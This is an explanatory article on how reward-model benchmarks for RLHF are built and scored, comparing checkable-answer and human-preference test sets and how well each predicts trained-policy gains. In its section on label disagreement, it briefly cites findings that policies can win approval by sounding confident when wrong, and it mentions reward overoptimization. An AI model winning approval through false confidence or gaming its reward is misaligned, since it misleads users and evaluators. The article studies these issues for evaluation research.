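# Checkable-answer and human-preference test sets for reward models: which better predicts gains in the trained policy

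## What is a reward-model benchmark meant to predict?

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, with higher scores meant for better responses. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement when they train chatbots and other language models. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or answer well. Developers commonly address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

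*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score from the reward model.

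A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more stored responses, one of which is labeled "better". The benchmark score is the share of prompts for which the reward model rates that response highest. Developers want this score to predict how good a policy they will get by training with the reward model.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The usual training data are pairs: one prompt, one chosen response and one rejected response. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

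$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, this means minimizing the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

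Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that the chosen response is preferred, and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would strongly push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Benchmarks avoid this problem by checking how each model ranks responses to the same prompt.

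The formula works wherever the labels come from. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), they usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. A developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and Lambert notes that training on such pairs still produces an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO

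The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires generating $N$ responses for each one shown.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the weights. In each round the policy writes fresh responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes the tokens (word pieces) of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses less so. A further network, the critic, estimates what to expect, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, so that the quantity to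 maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like its training examples.

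Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without the loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known form of the best policy for the objective above: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

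$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Training on a fixed set of pairs then makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones.

In its original form, DPO needs no separate reward model, but a reward model can supply the pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy and had each reward model score them. They used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. In this setup, the reward model scores responses only once, before the policy changes. Under PPO, it must keep scoring new responses as the policy changes, which leaves more room for overoptimization, where a higher reward score goes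 with lower true quality.

### Pairwise accuracy and its two kinds of label

Most benchmarks report some form of pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled better response higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r(x, y_{\text{better}}) > r(x, y_{\text{worse}})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Random guessing scores 50% when a benchmark compares two responses, but some benchmarks compare one good response with several bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses three bad ones, which lowers the chance score to 25%. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call ranking accuracy the primary metric for reward models and give a practical reason for its popularity, which is that it requires only labels, not a numerical measure of each response's true quality. Ranking accuracy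 is also coarse, because it ignores how far apart the reward model scores the responses and counts every wrong ordering equally.

The label "better" can be based on a fact or on somebody's choice. A math item from Malik and colleagues asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response works through the angles and answers that the triangle is acute and scalene. Another states that 80° is more than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. A program can identify the correct response by comparing both with the answer key. A correctness subset consists of items labeled by this kind of check, either against a known answer or by running unit tests on code.

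There is no answer key for a prompt such as "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish," which Lambert gave to two chatbots in *Lecture 8*. A user who entered this prompt on Chatbot Arena, a public website, would see poems by two anonymous models and vote for one. The chosen poem would count as the better response, and the item would belong in a human-preference subset. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with one human-preference part and one checkable-answer part.

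Human votes and correctness checks can disagree about the same pair of responses. Frick and colleagues base their correctness labels on the assumption that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but most voters are not experts on what they ask about. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that policies can win approval by sounding confident when they are wrong. They also cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with no time limit. Correctness checks, however, can't compare responses to prompts that have no checkable answer.

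### Why developers want a cheap test

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues call this the "ultimate test" and describe it as prohibitively expensive. A team with ten candidate reward models would need ten training runs and ten evaluations, and more of each whenever it improved a candidate. Cost limited Frick and colleagues' own validation experiment to nine reward models, and it still took 12,190 human votes.

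Malik and colleagues say a reward-model benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use and save the computation needed to test it directly. The amount of computation depends on the use. For best-of-N, they could test 113 reward models, because all of them could rank the same stored responses. For PPO, where every reward model needs its own training run, they tested 17. Scoring a reward model on their benchmark takes one pass over the responses to 1,865 prompts.

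High reward-model accuracy is useful as a means to a good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. A reward model with high benchmark accuracy can also produce a poor policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

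### What it means for a benchmark to predict

To test whether a benchmark predicts how much a trained policy will improve, researchers score several reward models on it. They then train one policy with each reward model, keeping the starting policy, prompts and training method the same, and measure how much each policy improves. Finally, they check how closely the improvements follow the benchmark scores. The figures below are invented for illustration.

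| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Policy gain in human votes (points) | Policy gain on a math test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 64 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 68 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 72 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 76 | 15 | 4 |

Pearson correlation measures how near the paired numbers lie to a straight line. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages of the two lists,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

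The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For accuracy and the gain in human votes, the numerator is 116 and the denominator is $\sqrt{160 \times 130}$, or about 144, so $r$ is 0.80.

Spearman correlation discards the sizes and compares the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a reward model's two ranks and there are $n$ reward models without ties, then

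$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

From lowest to highest, the order is A, B, C, D, E by accuracy and B, A, C, D, E by votes. A and B each differ by one rank, which gives $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. The Pearson correlation is lower because E's gain of 15 lies far off the line; if E had gained 5, both correlations would be 0.90. The ranking may matter more to a developer who only wants to pick the best candidate, but a developer who wants to know how much gain to expect from another point of accuracy also needs the sizes of the gains.

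With only five reward models, a single change can shift the correlation considerably. If D and E had swapped their results in human votes, Pearson would drop from 0.80 to 0.50 and Spearman from 0.90 to 0.80. The correlation also depends on how widely the scores are spread. *R-Align* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and the performance of the trained policies. All the reward models in that comparison had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy did little to distinguish them. A different score on the same dataset, which also takes into account the reward model's written rationale, had a correlation of 0.947.

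### Policy gain depends on the outcome

The last column of the table uses the same policies and benchmark scores but measures success with a math test. Both correlations fall to 0.10. The benchmark predicts human votes rather well but math scores hardly at all, so whether it predicts policy gain depends on which outcome is measured.

Real policies show the same split. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. Yet RLHF training also lowered scores on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation task. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, without lowering labeler preference. A researcher with only the labelers' votes would have missed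 the lower scores, and the tests alone might have led them to conclude that the training had failed.

The choice of reward model can matter much more for one outcome than for another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares policies trained with reward models of different sizes. The largest reward model produced the best scores on ArenaHard, an automated test of chat responses. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, policies trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model were about 3% more accurate than those trained with the 7-billion-parameter one. On coding tests the differences stayed within 1%, so a benchmark had almost no difference to predict.

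Researchers do not share a common outcome for reward-model benchmarks to predict. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe evaluation after RLHF in terms of win rates, with human raters or a judge model choosing between responses. Frick and colleagues use the Arena Score, a rating that they fit to blind user votes on Chatbot Arena with the Bradley-Terry model. Malik and colleagues average the policy's results over standard tests, many of which have checkable answers. Correlations with Arena Score and with this average measure different things, even when both papers' tables label the outcome "downstream performance".

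## How are the two kinds of test set built and scored?

PPE contains both kinds of test set, so it shows how they differ. Frick and colleagues avoided two common ways of making test pairs. In some benchmarks, a language model chooses the better response and a person checks the choice, which can carry the model's biases into the labels. Others deliberately add errors to a good response, but these are unlike the errors language models make on their own.

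### Votes from Chatbot Arena

A Chatbot Arena "battle" consists of a user's prompt, two anonymous responses and the user's vote. Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular, high-ranking models, favoring those already trained with some form of RLHF because they expected these to be harder for reward models to judge. They sampled 50,000 battles so that each model appeared about equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, they kept a sample of 16,038 pairs.

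The prompts cover more than 121 languages, and about 55% are in English. They include 2,564 math prompts, many of which presumably have a checkable answer, but the label is still the user's vote. Users can also declare a tie. Frick and colleagues exclude ties from pairwise accuracy because a tie does not show which response is better. They can repeat the collection with newer models at any time, which limits the damage if the test pairs leak into training data.

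Accuracy treats each battle separately. Frick and colleagues also use the battles to test whether a reward model can rank the 20 chatbots. The reward model picks a winner in every battle, which gives each chatbot a win rate against each of the others. Several metrics compare the result with the one from human votes:

- Spearman and Kendall correlation compare the two rankings of the 20 chatbots.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation compares the win rates themselves, one chatbot's row at a time.
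- Separability is the share of chatbot pairs that the reward model's results tell apart with confidence, and confidence agreement measures whether those confident orderings match the human ones.
- The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

A reward model can judge individual battles poorly and still rank the chatbots well. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the reward models tested (56.6%) but the highest Spearman correlation (0.95). Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 battles, so errors that favor no chatbot in particular largely cancel out. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, while Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank models.

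### Thirty-two responses to each checkable prompt

The correctness part takes its prompts from five public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, MATH has mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. MBPP-Plus has short Python programming problems, and unit tests check the solutions. IFEval has instructions, such as a word limit, and a program can check whether a response follows them.

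Frick and colleagues drew 500 random prompts from each benchmark, or used every prompt if there were fewer than 500, and sampled 32 responses per prompt from a single model. They did this with two small open models, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Because all 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, a reward model can't score well just by recognizing which response a stronger chatbot wrote. The setup is also closer to RLHF, where the reward model compares responses from one policy.

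The team used a symbolic solver to test whether answers to MATH problems were equal to the answer key, because comparing them character by character would have marked 7/4 wrong where the key had 1¾. On MBPP-Plus, some models produced almost the same program 32 times, so the team asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied. The team also found some of the programming instructions ambiguous, so they added a few test cases to the prompt as examples and kept the more extensive set for checking the programs.

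They then dropped every prompt with 32 correct responses or none, since the reward model's choice makes no difference there. They also dropped most prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct responses (at most three or at least 29 out of 32). Above 90%, the prompt is too easy, because even a random pick is nearly always correct. Below 10%, the few correct responses may be lucky guesses at a multiple-choice question, with nonsensical reasoning. A reward model that rightly gave these responses low scores would lose points on the test. Some lucky guesses remain after filtering, because a model that guesses at random among GPQA's four options is right about 8 times in 32, well inside the permitted range.

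From what remained, the team sampled up to 128 prompts per model and benchmark. This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

### Scoring the correctness part

Frick and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. They kept this test small so they could also run it on language models acting as judges, which can't easily compare 32 responses at once.

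The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, uses all the responses. The team first rescales the reward model's scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Responses that score above a threshold are accepted. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the threshold is lowered. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct response has a higher rescaled score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect scoring.

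Best-of-K is the same procedure as best-of-N. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $S_K$ be a random group of $K$ responses to a prompt. The best-of-K curve shows how often the reward model's top choice is correct:

$$B(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_K} r(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Frick and colleagues summarize the curve with three numbers. The maximum is its highest point, and the end score is its value at $K = 32$. The loss compares the reward model's choice with the best response in the group and averages the squared difference over all group sizes:

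$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32} \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[\big(g(\text{chosen response}) - \max_{y \in S_K} g(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose there are five responses instead of 32 and, from the highest score to the lowest, they are wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. They form ten groups of two, and the reward model chooses the higher-scored response in each. It chooses the first response in four groups, the second in three, the third in two and the fourth in one. Only the second and third responses are right, so the model chooses a right response in 3 + 2 = 5 of the ten groups. The other rows are calculated the same way.

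| K | Possible groups | Groups where the choice is right | B(K) | Share of groups with a right response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maximum is 0.50, at K = 2, and the end score is 0. The last column gives the share of groups where the reward model chose a wrong response although a right one was available. Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, this share is also the squared error, and the loss is its average, 0.50.

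The same five responses form six pairs of one right and one wrong response. The reward model orders four of these pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%, well above chance, yet it picks a wrong response when choosing from all five. Pairwise accuracy depends on the whole ordering, but the end score depends only on the top-ranked response, so one wrong response with a very high score is enough to ruin it.

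Frick and colleagues show that many reward models' curves drop on MBPP-Plus as K grows, so the more programs the reward model can choose from, the less often its choice passes the unit tests. Some of these reward models also rank pairs badly. InternLM2-7B-Reward has a pairwise accuracy of 44% on MBPP-Plus, so it usually gives the failing program the higher score. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, its maximum score averages 0.57 over the five benchmarks and its end score averages 0.46. For Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model in the comparison, the averages are 0.63 and 0.61.

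The problem persists in more recent work. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) plots best-of-N curves for five reward models on PPE's correctness part. Some of the older models leveled off or fell at large N, while the two new ones kept improving on average, but by smaller amounts. One new model's average rose about three points from two candidates to four, but only about a quarter of a point from 16 to 32.

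### Length and the human vote

Frick and colleagues also tested a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that scores the longer response higher. The table compares it with five real reward models from their results. All columns but the last show pairwise accuracy in percent. The "shorter won" column covers only the human-preference pairs where the user voted for the shorter response.

| Reward model | Human part | Shorter won | Correctness part | MBPP-Plus only | Spearman, ranking of chatbots |
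|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 69 | 68 | 0.93 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 45.8 | 60 | 44 | 0.76 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 6.1 | 46 | 31 | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 | 61 | 49 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 54.0 | 64 | 74 | 0.69 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 56 | 59 | 0.95 |

The longer response won about 60% of the votes that were not ties, so a rule that always picks the longer response, regardless of content, scores 59.8% on the human part. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a model with 340 billion parameters, scores 59.3%. With roughly 16,000 votes, chance alone shifts each score by about 0.4 points, so the two scores are best treated as a tie. The two differ clearly in the other columns. The length rule scores below chance on correctness and gets almost every pair wrong when the shorter response won, while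 Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does better on those pairs than any other reward model or language-model judge in the comparison.

Preferring the longer response can be reasonable, since it may include something the user needed. But on MBPP-Plus the length rule is right only 31% of the time, so the longer response usually contained the failing program. On code prompts from Chatbot Arena, the same rule agrees with 61% of the votes. The prompts and responses differ, and the request for comments may have lengthened the MBPP-Plus responses for reasons unrelated to correctness. Even so, a reward model that learned to favor length from such votes would score worse on the unit-test pairs. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained on data meant to reduce such biases, has the best MBPP-Plus score in the table but falls slightly below the length rule on the human part.

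The two parts of PPE mostly agree on more ordinary reward models. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two scores across 17 reward models they had trained. The choice of test set matters most for reward models with an unusual weakness.

### What random label noise does to the scores

People also disagree for reasons other than length. Wang, He and colleagues analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators compare the same two responses, and found that in 45.6% of the pairs, each response had at least one annotator who preferred it. Asking about correctness instead of overall quality doesn't remove the disagreement. In HelpSteer2, where people rate single responses from 0 to 4, the ratings for correctness differed by at least two points in 42% of cases, almost as often as the ratings for helpfulness. Each pair in PPE's human part has only one vote, so the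 label depends on which user cast it.

Suppose that a reward model picks the truly better response with probability $a$, and that a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random. The reward model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

If two reward models have true accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, their measured accuracies differ by $(a_1 - a_2)(1-2e)$. With $e = 0.25$, this is half the true difference. Reward models with true accuracies of 70% and 80% would score 60% and 65%, and a perfect one would score 75%.

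A quarter is a plausible noise rate. If two annotators each flip a quarter of their labels independently, they agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of pairs. Wang, He and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. The calculation assumes that one response in each pair is truly better. When annotators disagree only because their tastes differ, neither response is truly better and the disagreement isn't noise.

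Frick and colleagues argue that a large number of votes mitigates the noise in individual labels. More votes make the measured accuracy more precise, which helps to tell 60% from 65%, but they don't restore the original ten-point difference. Random noise would also shrink measured gains on the human part. Athene-RM-70B scored 66.6% on the human part in 2024 and 69% on correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.6% and 75.1% for a later 8-billion-parameter reward model, a gain of four points on the human part and about six on correctness. Noise could explain the smaller gain, but so could many other differences between the two parts.

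Random label flips shrink the differences between reward models' scores without changing their expected order, but a bias that a reward model shares with the voters can change the order. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 75% scores 62.5% when its errors are independent of the voters' errors. It scores 100% if it makes the same errors as the voters, for example because both favor length, and 50% if it never makes the same error as they do.

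### Right answers from bad reasoning

Checkers also make errors. Most look only at the final answer, which can be right by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways this happens. In a "numerical coincidence", an invalid method happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", a correct equation suddenly appears after a series of wrong steps that do not support it. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers olympiad problems, logical fallacies and guessing account for most of the flawed solutions.

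Solutions with a correct final answer but a wrong step are more common on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer in *ProcessBench* (2024), human annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on one set of math problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Newer models still make these errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. They counted any false claim, even if the answer didn't depend on it, so not all of these solutions were right by luck.

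A checker that looks only at the final answer can mislabel a pair. Suppose one response sets up the problem properly but makes an arithmetic error in the last line, while the other guesses the correct answer. The checker marks the guess as better, so a reward model that prefers the careful response is marked wrong. In RLHF, though, a developer may well want the reward model to prefer the careful response.

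The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions and found an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer for 16 of them. Their questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection chosen for its difficulty, so the keys of PPE's five benchmarks may be more reliable. If 5% of the correctness labels were randomly flipped, the differences between reward models would shrink by a tenth, according to the same formula for random noise.

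Correctness labels also don't measure how well a correct response is explained. PPE never pairs two correct responses, so a clear explanation and a muddled one count the same if both reach the right answer. Anyone who wants a policy that explains well needs another test for that.

### More preference data helps on one kind of test set

If human-preference labels are noisier and more sensitive to style, a reward model could improve without scoring much higher on them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of responses from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each pair, the response with more net votes from users counted as the better one. During training, the researchers measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

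On the adversarial sets, where the worse response contains a planted error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily for all three model sizes. The six objective sets have checkable answers and include four of PPE's five correctness benchmarks. The smallest model improved on none of these six, and the largest improved on all of them. The middle one improved a little on MBPP-Plus and IFEval but got worse on harder sets such as GPQA. Forum users' votes can therefore teach a reward model to recognize correct answers, but only the largest model learned this reliably.

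There was no such trend on the subjective sets, which were the human-preference part of PPE, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and a set labeled by GPT-4. Loss on these sets soon leveled off, and in some cases it rose.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that style was influencing the results. To adjust for it, they fitted the labels to a combination of the reward model's score difference and the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. The adjustment hardly changed the results on the expert ratings, but it changed them considerably on the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels. Larger reward models and those trained on more data relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their scores wherever the labels favoured these features. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Style explains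 only part of the result, though, because more training data still brought no improvement. The team call this an open question.

The human part of PPE can still show improvement. When the team fine-tuned the largest model on HelpSteer2, starting from WorldPM instead of the ordinary language model raised style-adjusted accuracy on PPE's human part by 1.9 points and scores on the five correctness benchmarks by an average of 5.3 points.

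The WorldPM paper also tested how the extra data affected best-of-N. For each prompt, a small Qwen model generated 256 responses and WorldPM selected one. With the 72-billion-parameter version, results on the subjective test sets leveled off at around 3 million training pairs, while the selected responses kept improving on Arena Hard until about 10 million. On AlpacaEval, another automated chat test, they were best at only 0.6 million. Both tests use a language model as judge, but Arena Hard's instructions call for concise answers, while AlpacaEval scores rise with length unless they are corrected for it. A developer who stopped training when results on the subjective test sets leveled off would have missed the later gain on Arena Hard and already passed the best point for AlpacaEval.

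## Which test set predicted human votes after training?

To test whether PPE predicts human votes after training, Frick and colleagues trained one policy with each of nine reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the policies' responses. Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE correlated more strongly with the votes than average accuracy on the correctness part did. Accuracy on MATH problems alone correlated about as strongly as accuracy on the human-preference part. Nine reward models are too few to settle which score is the better predictor.

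### Nine reward models and one starting policy

Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent, general-purpose reward models that scored high on RewardBench, an earlier reward-model benchmark, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. They used each one to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open chat model with 8 billion parameters.

The team collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the same pool of Chatbot Arena battles as PPE's human part, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the training set of MATH. Llama generated 16 responses to each prompt, 128,000 in all. Each of the nine reward models scored these same responses, and its scores were used to build its own set of 8,000 training pairs. The team drew the random ranks of the rejected responses once and used them for all nine models, so that chance differences in the draw could not favor any model. They then ran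 DPO on each set with identical settings. The nine policies were designed to differ only in which responses the reward model preferred.

From September 10 to 16, 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. The site paired the models evenly and revealed their names only after each vote. An estimated 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, typically one each. (The paper's text counts 13 models in the comparison, but its results list 12, which also fits the reported average of 2,032 battles per model.)

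The table gives the Arena Scores, with 95% confidence intervals, and each reward model's pairwise accuracy on PPE. The starting policy scored 1178 (1168–1187), and the gain is the difference from that score.

| Reward model used in training | Arena Score | Gain | Human part (%) | Correctness part (%) | MATH only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | +38 | 66.6 | 69 | 79 |
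| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | +31 | 64.6 | 62 | 71 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | +26 | 62.1 | 60 | 73 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | +22 | 59.1 | 64 | 68 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 (1181–1198) | +11 | 60.6 | 61 | 71 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | −2 | 62.4 | 61 | 70 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | −5 | 56.6 | 56 | 63 |
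| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | −5 | 61.0 | 63 | 70 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | −6 | 59.3 | 61 | 65 |

On the Arena scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the best policy's 38-point gain corresponds to winning about 55% of battles against the starting policy. That edge is small, but it closes most of the gap in score between the starting policy and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that scored 1228.

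Only the top four policies have intervals entirely above the starting policy's. The bottom four scored slightly below it, well within the margin of error, so training with those reward models brought no visible benefit. For this experiment, a useful benchmark would mainly have to separate the reward models that help from those that have no effect. Reward model size would not have separated them, since the policy trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter model.

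### Accuracy predicts, model rankings do not

Frick and colleagues correlated every PPE metric with the Arena Scores. On the human-preference part, pairwise accuracy was the best predictor, while row-wise Pearson correlation, separability and confidence agreement had some predictive power. On the correctness part, the average over the five domains correlated well with the scores on every metric, especially accuracy and AUC, and MATH was the best single domain. The team concluded that accuracy on the human-preference part predicts human votes better than the correctness metrics do, since "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align."

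The metrics for how well a reward model ranks the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best of the nine reward models at ranking the chatbots but produced one of the weakest policies. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the worst at ranking them but produced the fourth-best policy. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts the outcome better because it measures preferences pair by pair, while a ranking of chatbots averages over many pairs. The training procedure is consistent with this explanation. All 16 responses to a prompt came from the same Llama model, so being able to tell which chatbots are generally better did not help a reward model choose among them.

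Other researchers treat agreement with chatbot ratings as a goal in itself. *CHARM* (2025) compares reward models' average scores for different chatbots with the chatbots' Arena ratings, and calls unjustifiably high scores for certain chatbots "model preference bias". Correcting this bias may be worthwhile for evaluation, but Frick and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that the correction would improve a policy trained on its own samples.

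### Recomputing the correlations

The captions of the paper's correlation charts describe Pearson correlations between rankings, which are equivalent to Spearman correlations. The results below include both Spearman correlations and Pearson correlations on the actual scores, recomputed from the nine reward models' published pairwise accuracies and Arena Scores. The intervals are for the Pearson correlations.

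| PPE accuracy on | Pearson, actual scores | 95% interval | Pearson, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human part | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Correctness part, average | 0.60 | −0.11 to 0.90 | 0.44 |
| MATH | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.49 | −0.26 to 0.87 | 0.23 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.41 | −0.35 to 0.84 | 0.43 |
| IFEval | 0.16 | −0.57 to 0.74 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | −0.57 to 0.74 | 0.05 |

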